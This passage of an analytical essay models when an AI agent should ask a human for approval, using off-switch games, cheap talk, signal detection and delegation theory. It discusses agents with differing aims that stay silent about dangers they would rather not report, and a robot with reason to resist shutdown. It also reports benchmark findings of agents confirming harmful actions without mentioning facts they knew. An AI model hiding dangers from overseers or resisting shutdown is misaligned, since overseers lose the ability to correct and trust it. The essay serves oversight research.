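For the same reason, giving her more information can lower the team's payoff. Garber and colleagues prove that this can happen when the human is unaware, but never under the best pair of rules. Suppose the chance of a hazard is 30% on half of all days and 40% on the rest, and a maintenance log shows both sides which kind of day it is. Without the log, both sides know only the 35% average, a myopic operator always stops hazardous retrievals, and the gain from asking is 112. With the log, she approves everything on the 30% days, and the average gain falls to 64.

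### Choosing before or after the request

Tong's operator has to choose before she knows whether the robot is asking. To choose well, she must work out what a request would mean if it arrived. Cohen and Li (2022), in *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium*, propose a theory in which people neglect what hypothetical events would reveal but draw inferences from events they observe.

One of their examples is a trade between two people that happens only if both accept. The second person can't tell some cases apart, and in those cases the first accepts only when the trade would be bad for her. If both choose at once, the theory predicts that she overlooks this and accepts. If she sees the first person accept before she chooses, it predicts that she works out why and declines.

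In the warehouse example, the theory implies that an operator who commits in advance will approve, because she relies on the average of +49. An operator who decides after seeing a request, and knows that the robot asks only about hazards, will stop the retrieval. A designer might therefore be able to eliminate the region of avoidable harm just by having the operator decide after the request appears.

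Seeing the request wouldn't be enough if the robot had never asked before, because she also needs to know the robot's rule. Without it, her inference would depend on how she interpreted the unexpected request. If she thought it was an error, equally likely on safe and hazardous retrievals, her estimate would stay at 30% and she would approve.

### Learning from accidents

Tong next lets the operator learn over repeated rounds with a lasting hazard, such as weak shelving. A myopic operator ignores requests but can still learn from what happens when the robot acts. She raises her estimate of the chance of a hazard after each bad outcome and lowers it after each good one. Once her estimate passes q\*, she is willing to stop retrievals, and asking becomes worthwhile for the robot.

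If the hazard is real, the expected number of executed actions before she reaches that point lies between

L/η and (L + M)/η.

L is the distance between her starting estimate and q\*, measured in log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of a hazard and the probability of no hazard. η is the average amount by which one outcome moves her log-odds towards the truth, and M is the most that a single outcome can move them towards "hazardous". M appears because the last outcome may move her estimate well past the threshold.

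Suppose that a bad outcome has a probability of 0.3 if there is a hazard and 0.1 if there isn't. If she initially thinks a hazard is 30% likely, L is 0.18, η is 0.154 and M is 1.10, so the expected number of actions is between 1.2 and 8.3. A bad outcome on the first retrieval would raise her estimate to 56%. A good one would lower it to 25%, and a bad one after that would raise it to 50%. A single bad outcome in the first four retrievals is enough to give the robot a reason to warn her, and if there is a hazard, the chance of at least one is 76%. But if the first four go well, a bad fifth raises her estimate to only 32%, and the robot still has no reason to warn her.

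This is an expensive way to learn. At an average loss of 840 per hazardous retrieval, the bounds correspond to a total loss of roughly 1,000 to 7,000 for an operator who minds, compared with 100 for a request. The evidence is much clearer in Tong's own warehouse example, where a hazardous retrieval ends with a toppled or dropped load 90% of the time and a safe one never does. The first accident therefore proves there was a hazard, and it takes 1.1 hazardous retrievals on average. The formula doesn't cover that case, because it requires every outcome to be possible both with and without a hazard.

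The result also depends on the hazard being the same each time. If each shelf were hazardous or safe independently of the others, and the operator already knew that 30% were hazardous, she would learn nothing about the next shelf from accidents on earlier ones, so she would stay below q\* indefinitely. Many software agents work in conditions closer to this, since an operator can infer little from a faulty database command about whether the next email is safe to send.

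### Asking now to be believed later

The robot can speed up the operator's learning by asking for approval before she is ready to respond. In Tong's version, it asks in every round when there is a hazard and never otherwise. The operator takes the request into account a round late, so she approves the first hazardous retrieval based on her old belief. From the second round on, she is certain of the hazard and, if she minds it, stops every retrieval.

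The first request therefore prevents nothing, and its benefits all come later. Tong weights them by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which is the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. Compared with never asking, the policy pays off if b is above

b\*\* = b\*/γ.

The threshold rises from 0.12 to 0.13 when γ is 0.9, and to 0.24 when γ is 0.5. The robot should be less willing to accept losses now in order to be believed later if the job will soon end or the operator will soon be replaced. For b = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the policy is worth 2,780 more than never asking, summed over all future rounds when the hazard is real.

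The policy wastes requests by design, because the robot keeps asking an operator who has shown that she doesn't mind the hazard. She shows this in the second round, when she knows about it and approves anyway. If the robot then stopped asking her, the advantage would rise from 2,780 to 3,185.

The comparison with never asking also favors asking, because it assumes that the operator never oversees unless the robot asks. Tong's result on learning from accidents implies that the operator will eventually be willing to oversee anyway. Tong doesn't compare asking early with waiting for the operator to learn, since that would require the full distribution of waiting times, not just the average. The best policy might combine the two, but it isn't known, nor is whether it has a simple threshold.

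Tong's slow operator is unusual because she ignores a request when she makes her choice but believes it completely afterwards. She can believe it completely only if she knows that the robot asks about nothing but hazards. Early asking can therefore help an operator who understands the rule and reacts late, but not one who doesn't know the rule or doesn't trust it, which are two of the three reasons Tong gives for myopia.

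### More choices for the robot and the operator

Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, Tong's robot can't decline to act. If it knows of a hazard, it must either go ahead or ask. Real agents can often decline. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents know when not to act, counts any of three responses to a high-stakes instruction as correct: declining the risky action, asking for confirmation, or completing the safe parts while refusing the dangerous part.

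This third choice would remove much of the avoidable harm, even with a myopic operator. Suppose a retrieval is worth 430 to an operator who doesn't mind the hazard, whether or not a hazard is present. Declining a hazardous retrieval would then save 840 half the time and give up 430 the other half. If the robot declined all of them, the average gain would be 0.3 × (420 − 215) = 61.5. That is about two-thirds of the 96 available from asking, and the operator wouldn't need to interpret anything.

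Declining does better than asking if the robot is fairly sure that she minds (b above about 0.77 on these figures), and better than going ahead if b is above 0.34. A myopic operator would then cause avoidable harm only when b was between 0.12 and 0.34. With such an operator, the robot does best to go ahead in that range because she probably doesn't mind, but asking an attentive operator would be better. Asking is valuable because the operator has information of her own. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an AI never needs to defer to a human if it knows everything relevant that she knows.

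Tong also restricts the operator to stopping the retrieval, on the grounds that she has no technical knowledge, but even a non-technical operator might be able to order a slow retrieval instead. Suppose a slow retrieval is always safe and worth 300 to her. A myopic operator who minds would then prefer it to a fast one, which is worth +49 on average, so she would intervene when asked, and the robot would ask about hazards. The threshold q\* would fall from 34% to about 10%. A good fallback therefore makes each intervention more valuable and also protects the team against myopia.

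In Tong's game, stopping cancels one retrieval and leaves the robot running. This matters because in Freedman and Gleave's repeated version of the off-switch game, a robot told to shut down may have reason to stay on, since it could still find a better action in later rounds. Adding a "wait" response, which rejects the current proposal but keeps the robot available, removes that reason.

### A robot that can be wrong

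The team's threshold doesn't depend on the chance of a hazard, but only because the robot is never mistaken. A robot that relied on the warning sign from the earlier examples would sometimes be wrong, since the sign appears for 80% of hazards and 5% of safe cases. With q at 30%, a request from this robot would mean an 87% chance of a hazard. The operator should still stop the retrieval, but the gain falls from 96 to about 66.

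With q at 1%, the chance of a hazard given a request is only 14%. This is below the 34% threshold, so an operator who knows the agent's rule and applies Bayes' rule perfectly should approve. With b at 0.5, asking is worthwhile only if q is above about 6%. For any realistic agent, the base rate therefore affects even the best pair of rules, and an operator who approves a request isn't necessarily myopic.

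An agent may also have the relevant information without using it. *SEAM* (2026) tested computer-use agents, which operate software through its on-screen interface, on tasks where a recorded fact about a person made an action harmful. The models identified the harm when researchers asked about it directly, but often confirmed the action when working as agents. In 98.8% of the harmful runs without extended reasoning, the agent never mentioned the fact before confirming.

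The researchers also asked agents whether to proceed or stop. The agents answered "stop" in 29–45% of harmful tasks when the fact was in the record they were viewing, but in only 2–14% when they had read it in an email some screens earlier. A robot that asked about only one hazard in ten would bring a gain of 9.6 instead of 96. When it didn't ask, the chance of a hazard would still be 28%, down from 30%.

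### More types, linked beliefs and different goals

Tong's thresholds apply to two kinds of operator and two states of the shelf. The general result covers any finite number of each, but it requires a search over pairs of rules, like the coordinator's, instead of giving a formula.

With more states, the prior probabilities also matter again. Suppose the robot asks about two faults, A and B, because different operators care about different ones. For one operator, a retrieval is worth −840 with fault A and +430 with fault B. Unless the request names the fault, she has to guess which one it concerns, and she should stop the retrieval only if the chance of A is above 34%.

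The formulas for b\* and q\* also assume that whether the operator minds is independent of whether there is a hazard. A warehouse might instead assign its most careful operators to its most dangerous aisles. If half the operators mind, and hazards occur on 40% of their retrievals and 20% of the others', the overall rate is still 30%. But a careful operator who knows the rate in her own aisle expects an average value of −78, so she will stop retrievals when asked even if she is myopic. If the assignments were reversed, she would estimate the hazard rate at 20% and be deeper inside the region of avoidable harm. Tong leaves open how such links change the regions in general.

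Whether the operator can believe a request depends most on the assumption of a shared payoff, under which the robot never gains by hiding a hazard. Overman and Bayati offer some protection when payoffs differ. They guarantee that an agent's gain from acting alone can't harm the human, provided that incentives have a particular structure and that asking is a burden. They show that the assumption about asking holds if, among other conditions, the human can only shut the system down and the action is worth at least as much to her as to the agent. A robot rewarded for every completed retrieval would break the last condition in the dangerous case, where the retrieval is worth −840 to her and a positive amount to the robot.

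Finally, in Tong's game the operator's beliefs change from round to round, but the warehouse stays the same. A toppled stack that blocked an aisle would affect every later retrieval, just as a deleted file can affect every later step of a coding task. Tong leaves open which pair of rules is best when actions have such lasting effects.

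## Should a reviewer take the fact of being asked as evidence?

Tong's operator knows only the average risk and whether the robot has asked about a particular shelf. Most reviewers can also look at the proposed action. In the earlier examples, a request from the agent raises the chance that the action is harmful from 1% to 14%. Suppose the reviewer gives each request a quick check, which flags 60% of harmful actions and 20% of harmless ones, then approves or stops the action. Stopping a harmless action costs the team $100 in lost work, and approving a harmful one costs $300, so she should stop an action if its chance of harm is above 25%.

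| Out of 10,000 proposed actions | Harmful | Harmless | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Actions her check would flag | 60 | 1,980 | 2.9% |
| Actions the agent asks about | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Requests her check flags | 48 | 99 | 33% |

If the reviewer ignores the fact of being asked, she treats a flagged request like any other flagged action, puts the chance of harm at 2.9% and approves it. Counting that fact raises her estimate to about 33%, so she stops the action. Neither the request nor the flag would justify stopping on its own, but together they do. Stopping the 147 flagged requests prevents $14,400 of harm and cancels $9,900 of useful work, a net gain of $4,500. She should still approve the 428 unflagged requests, which each have a 7.5% chance of harm.

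### The case for counting it

The general argument for using such evidence comes from a 1967 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces it back further, to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Good considers someone who can choose an action a now, or first learn some free evidence e and then choose. If P is her probability for each state s, and U is the value of an action in that state, then

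max over a of Σₛ P(s) U(a, s) ≤ Σₑ P(e) × [max over a of Σₛ P(s | e) U(a, s)].

On the left she picks one action for all cases, while on the right she picks the best action for each piece of evidence she might see. She could still pick that same action whatever she saw, which would give her the value on the left. So she expects to lose nothing by looking, and to gain if some possible evidence would change her choice.

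A simpler version applies to approvals. The reviewer's response takes effect only when the agent has asked, so it affects only the 575 requests. If she ignores the fact of being asked, she is choosing the best response for all 10,000 actions, although 9,425 of them go ahead whatever she decides.

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" as it stands and examines the proof's assumptions, such as that the evidence is free and that learning it does not change how well each action turns out. The first assumption is easy to meet here. By the time a request reaches the reviewer, it has already interrupted her, and taking it into account adds no further burden.

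The second condition needs more care, because the agent may change when it asks once it learns that requests lead to stops. If it shares the reviewer's payoff and knows her response rule, it will change its rule for asking only in ways that raise the team's expected payoff, though she then has to learn the new rule. An agent with different aims might start hiding dangers.

Good's theorem also concerns what the reviewer expects given her own beliefs. It doesn't protect her if those beliefs are wrong, and most of the objections below describe ways they could be.

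### Two standards of proof

Long before AI agents existed, engineers and psychologists studied this problem for operators who monitor a process with an automatic alarm. They used signal detection theory, in which a detector takes a noisy measurement and reports a signal if it exceeds a cutoff. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) describes the leading account, the *contingent criterion model* (Robinson and Sorkin, 1985). In this model, the operator sets her own cutoff after learning whether the alarm has sounded. She accepts weaker evidence of a signal if it has, and requires stronger evidence if it hasn't.

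Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the formula. The operator should report a signal if her own evidence favours it by at least a factor of

β = U × P(no signal | what the alarm did) / P(signal | what the alarm did),

where U is the cost of a false report divided by the cost of a missed signal. For the reviewer, U is 100/300. If she ignores the agent, her evidence has to favour harm by a factor of 33 before she should stop an action. After a request, a factor of 2.1 is enough. After silence, she would need a factor of 157. A flag from her quick check favours harm by a factor of 3, because it is three times as common on harmful actions. That is enough after a request and far too little otherwise.

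In Meyer and Kuchar's example, the operator and the alarm are equally good at telling signals from noise, and a missed signal is twice as bad as a false report. Without an alarm system, the operator's best cutoff for reporting a signal is −0.69, on a scale where zero is midway between the average measurements with and without a signal. With the system, the best cutoff drops to −1.32 after an alarm and rises to 0.31 when there is no alarm. When there is no signal, an operator using these cutoffs will wrongly report one 79% of the time after an alarm, but only 21% of the time when there is no alarm.

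The ratio between the two standards depends only on the alarm's accuracy. In the running example, the standard after silence is 76 times as high as the standard after a request, whatever the reviewer's skill or the costs.

The designer should also consider the reviewer when setting the alarm's threshold. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, observe that designers usually choose the threshold that best balances detections and false alarms for the alarm alone. Their analysis shows that this threshold is not the best one for the human and the alarm together.

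Suppose the agent can estimate the probability p that an action is harmful. If its decision were final, it should stop the action only when p is above 25%. If it can instead ask a reviewer who stops only what her check flags, asking gains 0.6 × $300 × p on average and loses 0.2 × $100 × (1 − p). Ignoring the burden of the interruption, the agent should therefore ask whenever p is above 10%. This threshold is lower because she will approve most of the harmless actions it asks about. If she were too busy to check and stopped everything she was asked about, the threshold would return to 25%.

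Meyer and Kuchar also estimate how much a pair can gain. They measure each party's sensitivity, d′, as the distance between the average measurements with and without a signal, in standard deviations. If d′ is H for the human and A for the alarm, the best possible value for the pair is roughly

√(H² + A² − 0.3HA).

The agent's rates of 80% and 5% correspond to a d′ of 2.49, and the reviewer's 60% and 20% to 1.10. Together they can reach at most about 2.56, only about 0.07 more than the agent alone. A reviewer who gives the agent's requests the wrong weight can easily lose more accuracy than her own check adds.

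### If the reviewer has the rule wrong

Suppose the agent still makes 575 requests but chooses them at random. Only about 6 will concern harmful actions, so the correct estimate for a flagged request is 2.9%, and the reviewer who thinks it is 33% makes a mistake each time she stops one. She prevents about $1,000 of harm but cancels about $11,400 of useful work. Her net loss of roughly $10,350 is more than twice what she would gain if she were right about the rule.

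A much smaller error is enough to reverse the decision. The reviewer should stop a flagged request only if the agent is at least 11 times as likely to ask about a harmful action as about a harmless one. Under the stated rule, the ratio is 16. If the agent asked about 8% of harmless actions instead of 5%, the ratio would be 10, and she should approve.

But a reviewer who ignores the fact of being asked reaches the same answer as one who is certain that the agent asks at random. A reviewer with doubts should average over the rules she thinks possible. If she is 80% sure of the stated rule and thinks that otherwise the requests are random, the chance of harm for a flagged request is about 28%, and she should still stop it. She should approve it only if her confidence in the rule is below about 70%.

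The reviewer can also find out which rule the agent follows by checking the outcomes of its requests, though not by counting them, since both rules produce 575. If she has 30 requests investigated thoroughly, the chance that none turns out to be harmful is about 1% under the stated rule and 74% if the agent asks at random.

Until she has such a record, whether it is worse to trust the agent too much or too little depends on how accurate it is. Meyer and Kuchar calculate that an operator who trusts a weak alarm too much can do worse than she would without it, while trusting it too little does almost no harm because it provides little information. With a very accurate alarm, trusting it too little is the worse mistake. This supports giving modest weight to requests from an untested agent and more as evidence of its accuracy builds up.

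### Counting the same evidence twice

Agents often explain why they are asking. Suppose an agent asks whenever it sees a warning sign, such as a command that would overwrite a live customer table, and describes the sign in its request. The sign is 16 times as common on harmful actions, so reading about it raises the reviewer's estimate that the action is harmful from 1% to 14%. If she then multiplies the odds by 16 again because the agent chose to ask, she counts the same sign twice and arrives at 72%. She would stop every request, even when her own check raised no flag, and the team would lose $25,500 compared with approving them all.

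The second step is wrong because the agent asks whenever it sees the sign, whether or not the action is harmful. Once the reviewer knows about the sign, she learns nothing more from being asked.

Garber and colleagues call the AI's observation *redundant* if it contains no information about the situation beyond what is in the human's own observation. They prove that in this case there is a best pair of rules in which the AI always asks, and an AI that always asks conveys nothing by asking. The same holds if the AI can send the human everything it has observed.

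Most requests don't tell the reviewer everything the agent knew. An agent that has read forty files and quotes one line from them may have had other reasons to hesitate, so its decision to ask is still some evidence beyond the reason it gives. The reviewer should count the request only to the extent that the agent knew more than it told her, and count the stated reason separately. Double counting is therefore a risk only when the agent explains its request, not when it just asks for a yes or no.

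### Shared blind spots

The same mistake is harder to notice when the overlap is between the agent's judgement and the reviewer's. Both might react to the word "delete" in a command, for example, or overlook a wrong currency in a payment file. The 33% figure holds only if her check is as likely to flag a harmless action that the agent asks about as any other harmless action. Suppose instead that it flags 60% of the harmless actions in the agent's requests, because whatever alarmed the agent also alarms her. Of the flagged requests, 48 would then be harmful and 297 harmless, so the chance of harm would be 14%, the same as before she looked, and she should approve.

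Sorkin and Woods built this overlap into their model, in which the human and the alarm both monitor partly correlated sources. Meyer and Kuchar assume no overlap in their calculations, but warn that real operators and alarms often have correlated information, so their estimates of the benefit are probably too high.

In the example, though, the overlap makes the flag uninformative, while the request remains just as informative. The reviewer can account for the overlap by measuring how often her check flags harmless requests, rather than harmless actions in general. If that rate is below 29%, she is right to stop a flagged request. She can also look at something the agent didn't, such as whether a customer is expecting the payment.

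### A reviewer who overreacts

Some reviewers may understand the rule and still give requests too much weight. Mosenhauer (2020), in *Essays on Counter Strategies Against Mistakes in Information Processing with Various Applications*, works out when a firm's owner should keep information from a manager with this bias, even though they share the same goal. Withholding news of fairly ordinary events keeps the manager to a plan that is good on average, but it reduces flexibility. When events are exceptional, the owner may prefer to share the news and accept the overreaction. Mosenhauer shows that withholding useful information can be worthwhile even when sending and reading it costs nothing.

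An agent can do better by asking less often if its reviewer reads too much into being asked. Suppose a reviewer stops everything she is asked about. Under the usual rule, she loses the team $25,500. If the agent instead asks only when the warning is very strong, which happens on 30% of harmful actions and 0.8% of harmless ones, she stops 30 harmful actions and about 79 harmless ones, and the team gains about $1,100. With a reviewer who updated correctly, the same change would reduce the gain from $4,500 to about $3,800, because the agent would no longer ask her about many cases that she could have handled well.

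This argument is about when the agent should ask, and it leaves open how a reviewer should read the requests she gets. It does contain one concession, that a reviewer who can't help treating every request as proof of danger would do better to ignore the fact of being asked and rely on her own check. Good's theorem doesn't apply to her, because it assumes people update by Bayes' rule.

### When a request is a reason to approve

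So far, counting a request has always made the reviewer more cautious. Garber and colleagues' partially observable off-switch game shows that it can also do the opposite. As in the original off-switch game, the AI can act, ask, or decline by switching itself off. In one example, the human sees a number and the AI sees a letter. The six combinations are equally likely, and the action has these payoffs:

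| Human sees | AI sees A | AI sees B |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | +1 | +1 |
| **2** | +2 | −3 |
| **3** | −4 | −4 |

Stopping or declining is worth zero. Suppose the human sees a 2. On her own evidence, the action is worth −0.5 on average, so she would stop it. But the best rule for the AI is to decline when it sees B and ask when it sees A. If she knows that rule, she can infer from a request that the action is worth +2, and she should approve. The average payoff is then 1/2.

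A human who ignores the fact of being asked stops the action whenever she sees a 2. The AI can then do no better than ask every time, and the average payoff drops to 1/3. Like the warehouse operator with the maintenance log, she would do better with less information. If she couldn't tell a 1 from a 2, she would approve both, since together they are worth +0.25 on average. The AI would screen out the B cases, and the average payoff would return to 1/2. A human who takes requests into account gets 1/2 whether or not she can tell a 1 from a 2.

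Whether a request should make the reviewer more or less concerned therefore depends on what the agent does when it doesn't ask. If it goes ahead with safe actions and asks about doubtful ones, a request is a warning. If it refuses dangerous actions and asks about the rest, a request is mildly reassuring. If it does some of each, the actions it asks about could be no more or less likely than average to be harmful.

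Giving the human better private evidence can also change what a request means. In a variant of Garber and colleagues' file-deletion example, the code is of type A or type B, and the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 of an operating system. If the human sees only the first digit of the version, the AI's best rule is to ask every time, so she learns nothing from being asked. If she sees the full number, the AI should run type A code without asking and ask only about type B, which raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3. She can then infer from a request that the code is type B, but this wouldn't change her answer, because the version number alone already leads her to the right one.

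Garber and colleagues also offer a practical reason why people might ignore requests. Finding the best pair of rules is NP-hard even in this small game, whereas working out the best response to one's own evidence is easy. But the hard problem is for whoever designs the rules to solve. Once the agent's rule is fixed, the reviewer only needs to know one more number, how much more often the agent asks about harmful actions than harmless ones.

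### What silence implies for spot checks

Only about 0.2% of the actions the agent takes without asking are harmful. If the reviewer ran her quick check on all 9,425 of them afterwards, it would flag 12 of the 20 harmful ones and 1,881 of the harmless ones. A flagged action would have only a 0.6% chance of being harmful, so the quick check is a poor way to catch harm among these actions, and it would be a mistake to reverse one just because it was flagged.

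Spot checks are better used to test whether the reviewer can trust the agent this much when it doesn't ask. The 0.2% figure depends on the agent asking about 80% of harmful actions, which the reviewer can't confirm from the requests alone because they don't show how many harmful actions the agent missed. Each inspection must be thorough enough to settle whether the action was harmful. The reviewer should choose the actions at random, or at least know how likely each was to enter the sample. If she inspected only actions that looked suspicious to her, she would learn nothing about dangers that neither she nor the agent notices.

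If the agent's silence carried no information about harm, 1% of its silent actions would be harmful, and a random sample of 300 would have about a 5% chance of containing no harmful ones. Finding none in a sample of that size is therefore fairly good evidence that silence is informative. Smaller changes are harder to detect. In the earlier example, where the agent became reluctant to ask and the harm rate in silence rose to 0.6%, a sample of 300 would contain about two harmful actions on average instead of fewer than one. Telling the two rates apart reliably would take a sample of about 3,000, which would contain 18 harmful actions on average instead of 6.

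### When to count the request

A reviewer should treat being asked as evidence if the agent asks about harmful and harmless actions at different rates and the request leaves out some of what led to it. How much weight to give it depends on the ratio between those rates and on how much her own check overlaps with the agent's judgement. She may not know either, but she can estimate their combined effect by having past requests that her check flagged investigated, and counting how many were for harmful actions. When a request comes with a reason, she should compare it only with past requests that gave similar reasons, which also avoids double counting.

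If a third of 150 such requests were harmful, the margin of error would be about 7.5 percentage points, just small enough to put the true rate above the 25% at which the reviewer should stop them. If the rate were close to 3%, she could ignore being asked and rely on her own check. With no record and no description of the agent's rule, she has little basis for moving far from her own estimate, and thoroughly investigating the first few dozen requests is more useful than guessing what they mean.

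## Can a request be believed when the agent's aims differ from the reviewer's?

Most of the agents discussed so far have shared the overseer's payoff, so they had no reason to hide a danger. Training may leave a real agent with a slightly different objective, one that puts more weight than the overseer does on avoiding interruptions or finishing tasks. The overseer then has to consider which dangers the agent would choose not to report.

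Economists call this kind of communication *cheap talk*. Messages are free to send, the receiver can't verify them, and they bind nobody. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the standard model, in which a better-informed sender reports to a receiver whose decision affects them both. In this model, the sender reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in, and communication is more informative when the two parties' preferences are closer.

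### A report from a biased agent

Suppose only the agent knows a job's harmfulness h, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The agent either reports danger or stays silent. The reviewer then sets a restriction r, from 0 (full access) to 1 (blocked). She wants r to equal h, and her loss is (r − h)². The agent does best with a lower restriction, r = h − d. Unlike in the earlier examples, the reviewer can restrict the job even if the agent stays silent.

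If d were zero, the agent could report danger whenever h was above 0.5, and the reviewer would set the restriction at 0.25 after silence and 0.75 after a report. If d is 0.1 and she keeps those restrictions, the agent stays silent about a job with h = 0.55, because it prefers a restriction of 0.45, which is closer to 0.25 than to 0.75. It also stays silent about every other job with h up to 0.6. Once she realises this, she raises the two restrictions to 0.3 and 0.8, which moves the agent's cutoff to 0.65. Each further adjustment is smaller, and the cutoff settles at 0.7. Reported jobs then have an average harmfulness of 0.85, and unreported jobs average 0.35.

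The cutoff t can also be found directly. Her best responses are t/2 after silence and (1 + t)/2 after a report. At the cutoff the agent must be indifferent between them, so its preferred restriction lies halfway between the two:

t − d = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2] = t/2 + 1/4, which gives t = 1/2 + 2d.

At d = 0.25 the cutoff reaches 1, so the agent never reports. At this and any higher d, the reviewer learns nothing from the agent and sets the restriction at 0.5 for every job.

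A more detailed form wouldn't help much. With several grades of danger, the same indifference condition makes each interval 4d shorter than the one below it, so three grades are possible only if d is below 1/12. With d = 0.1, a form with ten grades would convey no more than a single warning. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof that interval equilibria exist, but supplied a correct proof of the theorem.

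Even when d is small or zero, the agent and reviewer can get stuck as in the earlier team example: the reviewer ignores reports, and the agent has no reason to make them informative.

### When the answer is only yes or no

Requests for approval are easier to believe because they usually get a simpler response. Suppose the reviewer can only approve or stop an action, wants to stop actions with h above 0.5, and can't intervene unless the agent asks. The agent would rather stop only actions with h above 0.5 + d, so it asks only about those. With d = 0.1, the actions it asks about have an average harmfulness of 0.8, so she should stop them. The same reasoning holds for any d below 0.5, twice the limit in the previous example.

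A larger bias towards acting makes a request stronger evidence of danger. With d = 0.3, the agent asks only when the danger is above 0.8, so the actions it asks about have an average danger of 0.9. But it also takes some actions without asking that the reviewer would have stopped, and these make up 30% of all actions. An agent with an equally strong bias towards caution would ask about everything above 0.2. The reviewer could then rely on its silence, but the average danger of the actions it asked about would be only 0.6. If she knows the direction of the bias, she therefore knows whether to be more sceptical of requests or of silence. She can estimate the size of a bias towards acting by randomly checking actions the agent took without asking.

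The reviewer can also ask for evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of *verifiable disclosure*, in which people can withhold information but not lie. Suppose the agent can attach test results that prove how harmful a job is, and the reviewer sets a restriction of 0.5 when no results are attached. The agent will then prove the harmfulness of every job below 0.5. The unproven jobs are all worse than that, so she should raise the restriction, which gives the agent a reason to prove more of them. Eventually she treats missing evidence as a sign of the worst case, however large d is. But this works only if she knows that the agent could have produced the evidence, and she has to look at evidence for nearly every job, so selective requests no longer reduce her workload.

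### Fixing the limits in advance

In the approve-or-stop example, the reviewer always stops what the agent asks about, so the outcome is the same as if the agent had decided alone. In the terms of Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, this reviewer has formal authority (the right to decide) but not real authority (effective control over decisions), which depends on who has the information.

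Overseers can instead decide beforehand what the agent may do without asking. Economists have studied such arrangements since Bengt Holmström's *On The Theory of Delegation*. A principal who lacks information chooses a set of permitted decisions, and a better-informed agent picks one of them. *Communicating About Endogenous Issues* (2026) points out that communication turns into delegation if the receiver publicly commits to a response rule first, because the rule gives the sender a menu of responses to choose from. A coding agent's sandbox is such a menu, and its limits hold whether or not the agent's reports are believable.

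The job-restriction example shows what the reviewer gains by committing. The table gives her average squared error, multiplied by 1,000:

| How the restriction is set | d = 0.1 | d = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| The same restriction for every job | 83 | 83 |
| She responds freely to a report or silence | 31 | 83 |
| She responds, but only with one of two levels fixed in advance | 26 | 48 |
| The agent sets it | 9.3 | 52 |
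| The agent sets it, subject to a minimum | 8.7 | 42 |

When the agent's bias is small, the reviewer does far better to let the agent set the restriction than to act on its reports. She accepts a restriction that is 0.1 too low on most jobs, but gets the full benefit of what the agent knows. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, concludes more generally that a principal should prefer delegation to communication as long as the conflict of interest isn't too large relative to her uncertainty. In the example, delegation without limits becomes worse than a single fixed restriction once d exceeds about 0.33.

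Adding a minimum improves delegation further, and the best minimum is d. It applies to jobs with harmfulness up to 2d. Their average harmfulness is d, so the minimum is right on average for the jobs it affects.

Dessein also finds that a principal who keeps a veto usually does worse than one who delegates fully, unless the conflict of aims is extreme. An approval request gives the reviewer such a veto. The right to refuse could therefore do harm, because it may change what the agent proposes. The finding is less useful as advice about AI agents, because an overseer seldom knows how large the conflict is, and a veto may be worth keeping for the rare case when the conflict is extreme.

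*Optimal Limited Authority for Principal* (Kolotilin, Li and Li, 2013) studies an intermediate arrangement, in which the principal can commit only to limiting the decisions she may make after hearing a report. With d = 0.1, the reviewer's best two levels are 0.26 and 0.74, and the agent then reports when danger exceeds 0.6 instead of 0.7. Both levels are lower than those she would choose once she has the message (0.30 after silence and 0.80 after a report), and this concession makes the agent more forthcoming. With d = 0.25, two fixed levels allow communication that would otherwise be impossible and do slightly better than unlimited delegation. The paper proves that limited authority can both improve communication and leave the principal better off than handing over the decision.

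An intermediary can also help. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* describes a minister who hears from a junior official through a senior one with the opposite bias. The senior official filters the information, which makes the junior more willing to reveal it, and for some degrees of conflict the minister does better by listening than by delegating. A cautious AI reviewer between an overeager agent and a human might have a similar effect, but the result depends on a particular pattern of biases that a developer would have to create and maintain.

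Delegation also means committing before anyone knows which decisions will come up. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that a principal should therefore compare the results she expects on the problems she would face herself with those she expects on the problems the agent would encounter. A capable agent may reach better opportunities, so delegating to it can be rational even if it is somewhat misaligned.

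### When an agent's gain can't hurt the human

Overman and Bayati instead look for conditions under which the agent's incentive to act alone does no harm. Their Oversight Game moves through a series of situations called states. In each state, the agent either acts alone ("plays") or asks, and the human either trusts or oversees. Each player's payoff is a discounted total, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before.

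Their theorem applies to *potential games*. In such a game, a single function Φ tracks both players' incentives: whenever one player alone changes policy, that player's total payoff and Φ change by the same amount. The payoffs then have the form

V(agent) = Φ + U(agent), where U(agent) depends only on the human's policy,

V(human) = Φ + U(human), where U(human) depends only on the agent's policy.

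Each player's U is the part of their payoff that their own policy can't affect. For the human, this includes the burden of being asked. The *ask-burden condition* requires that U(human) doesn't fall when the agent switches from asking to acting in a given state.

Under these two conditions, if the agent switches from asking to acting in one state and doesn't lose by it, the human doesn't lose either. The human's policy stays the same, so U(agent) does too, and the change in the agent's payoff equals the change in Φ. Since the agent doesn't lose, the change in Φ can't be negative. The change in the human's payoff is the change in Φ plus the change in U(human), and neither is negative.

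This means that whenever acting alone would leave the human worse off than asking, it would leave the agent worse off too. Overman and Bayati extend the result to a learning process. If an agent switches from asking to acting alone in one state after another, and no switch lowers its own payoff measured from the starting state, the human's payoff never falls.

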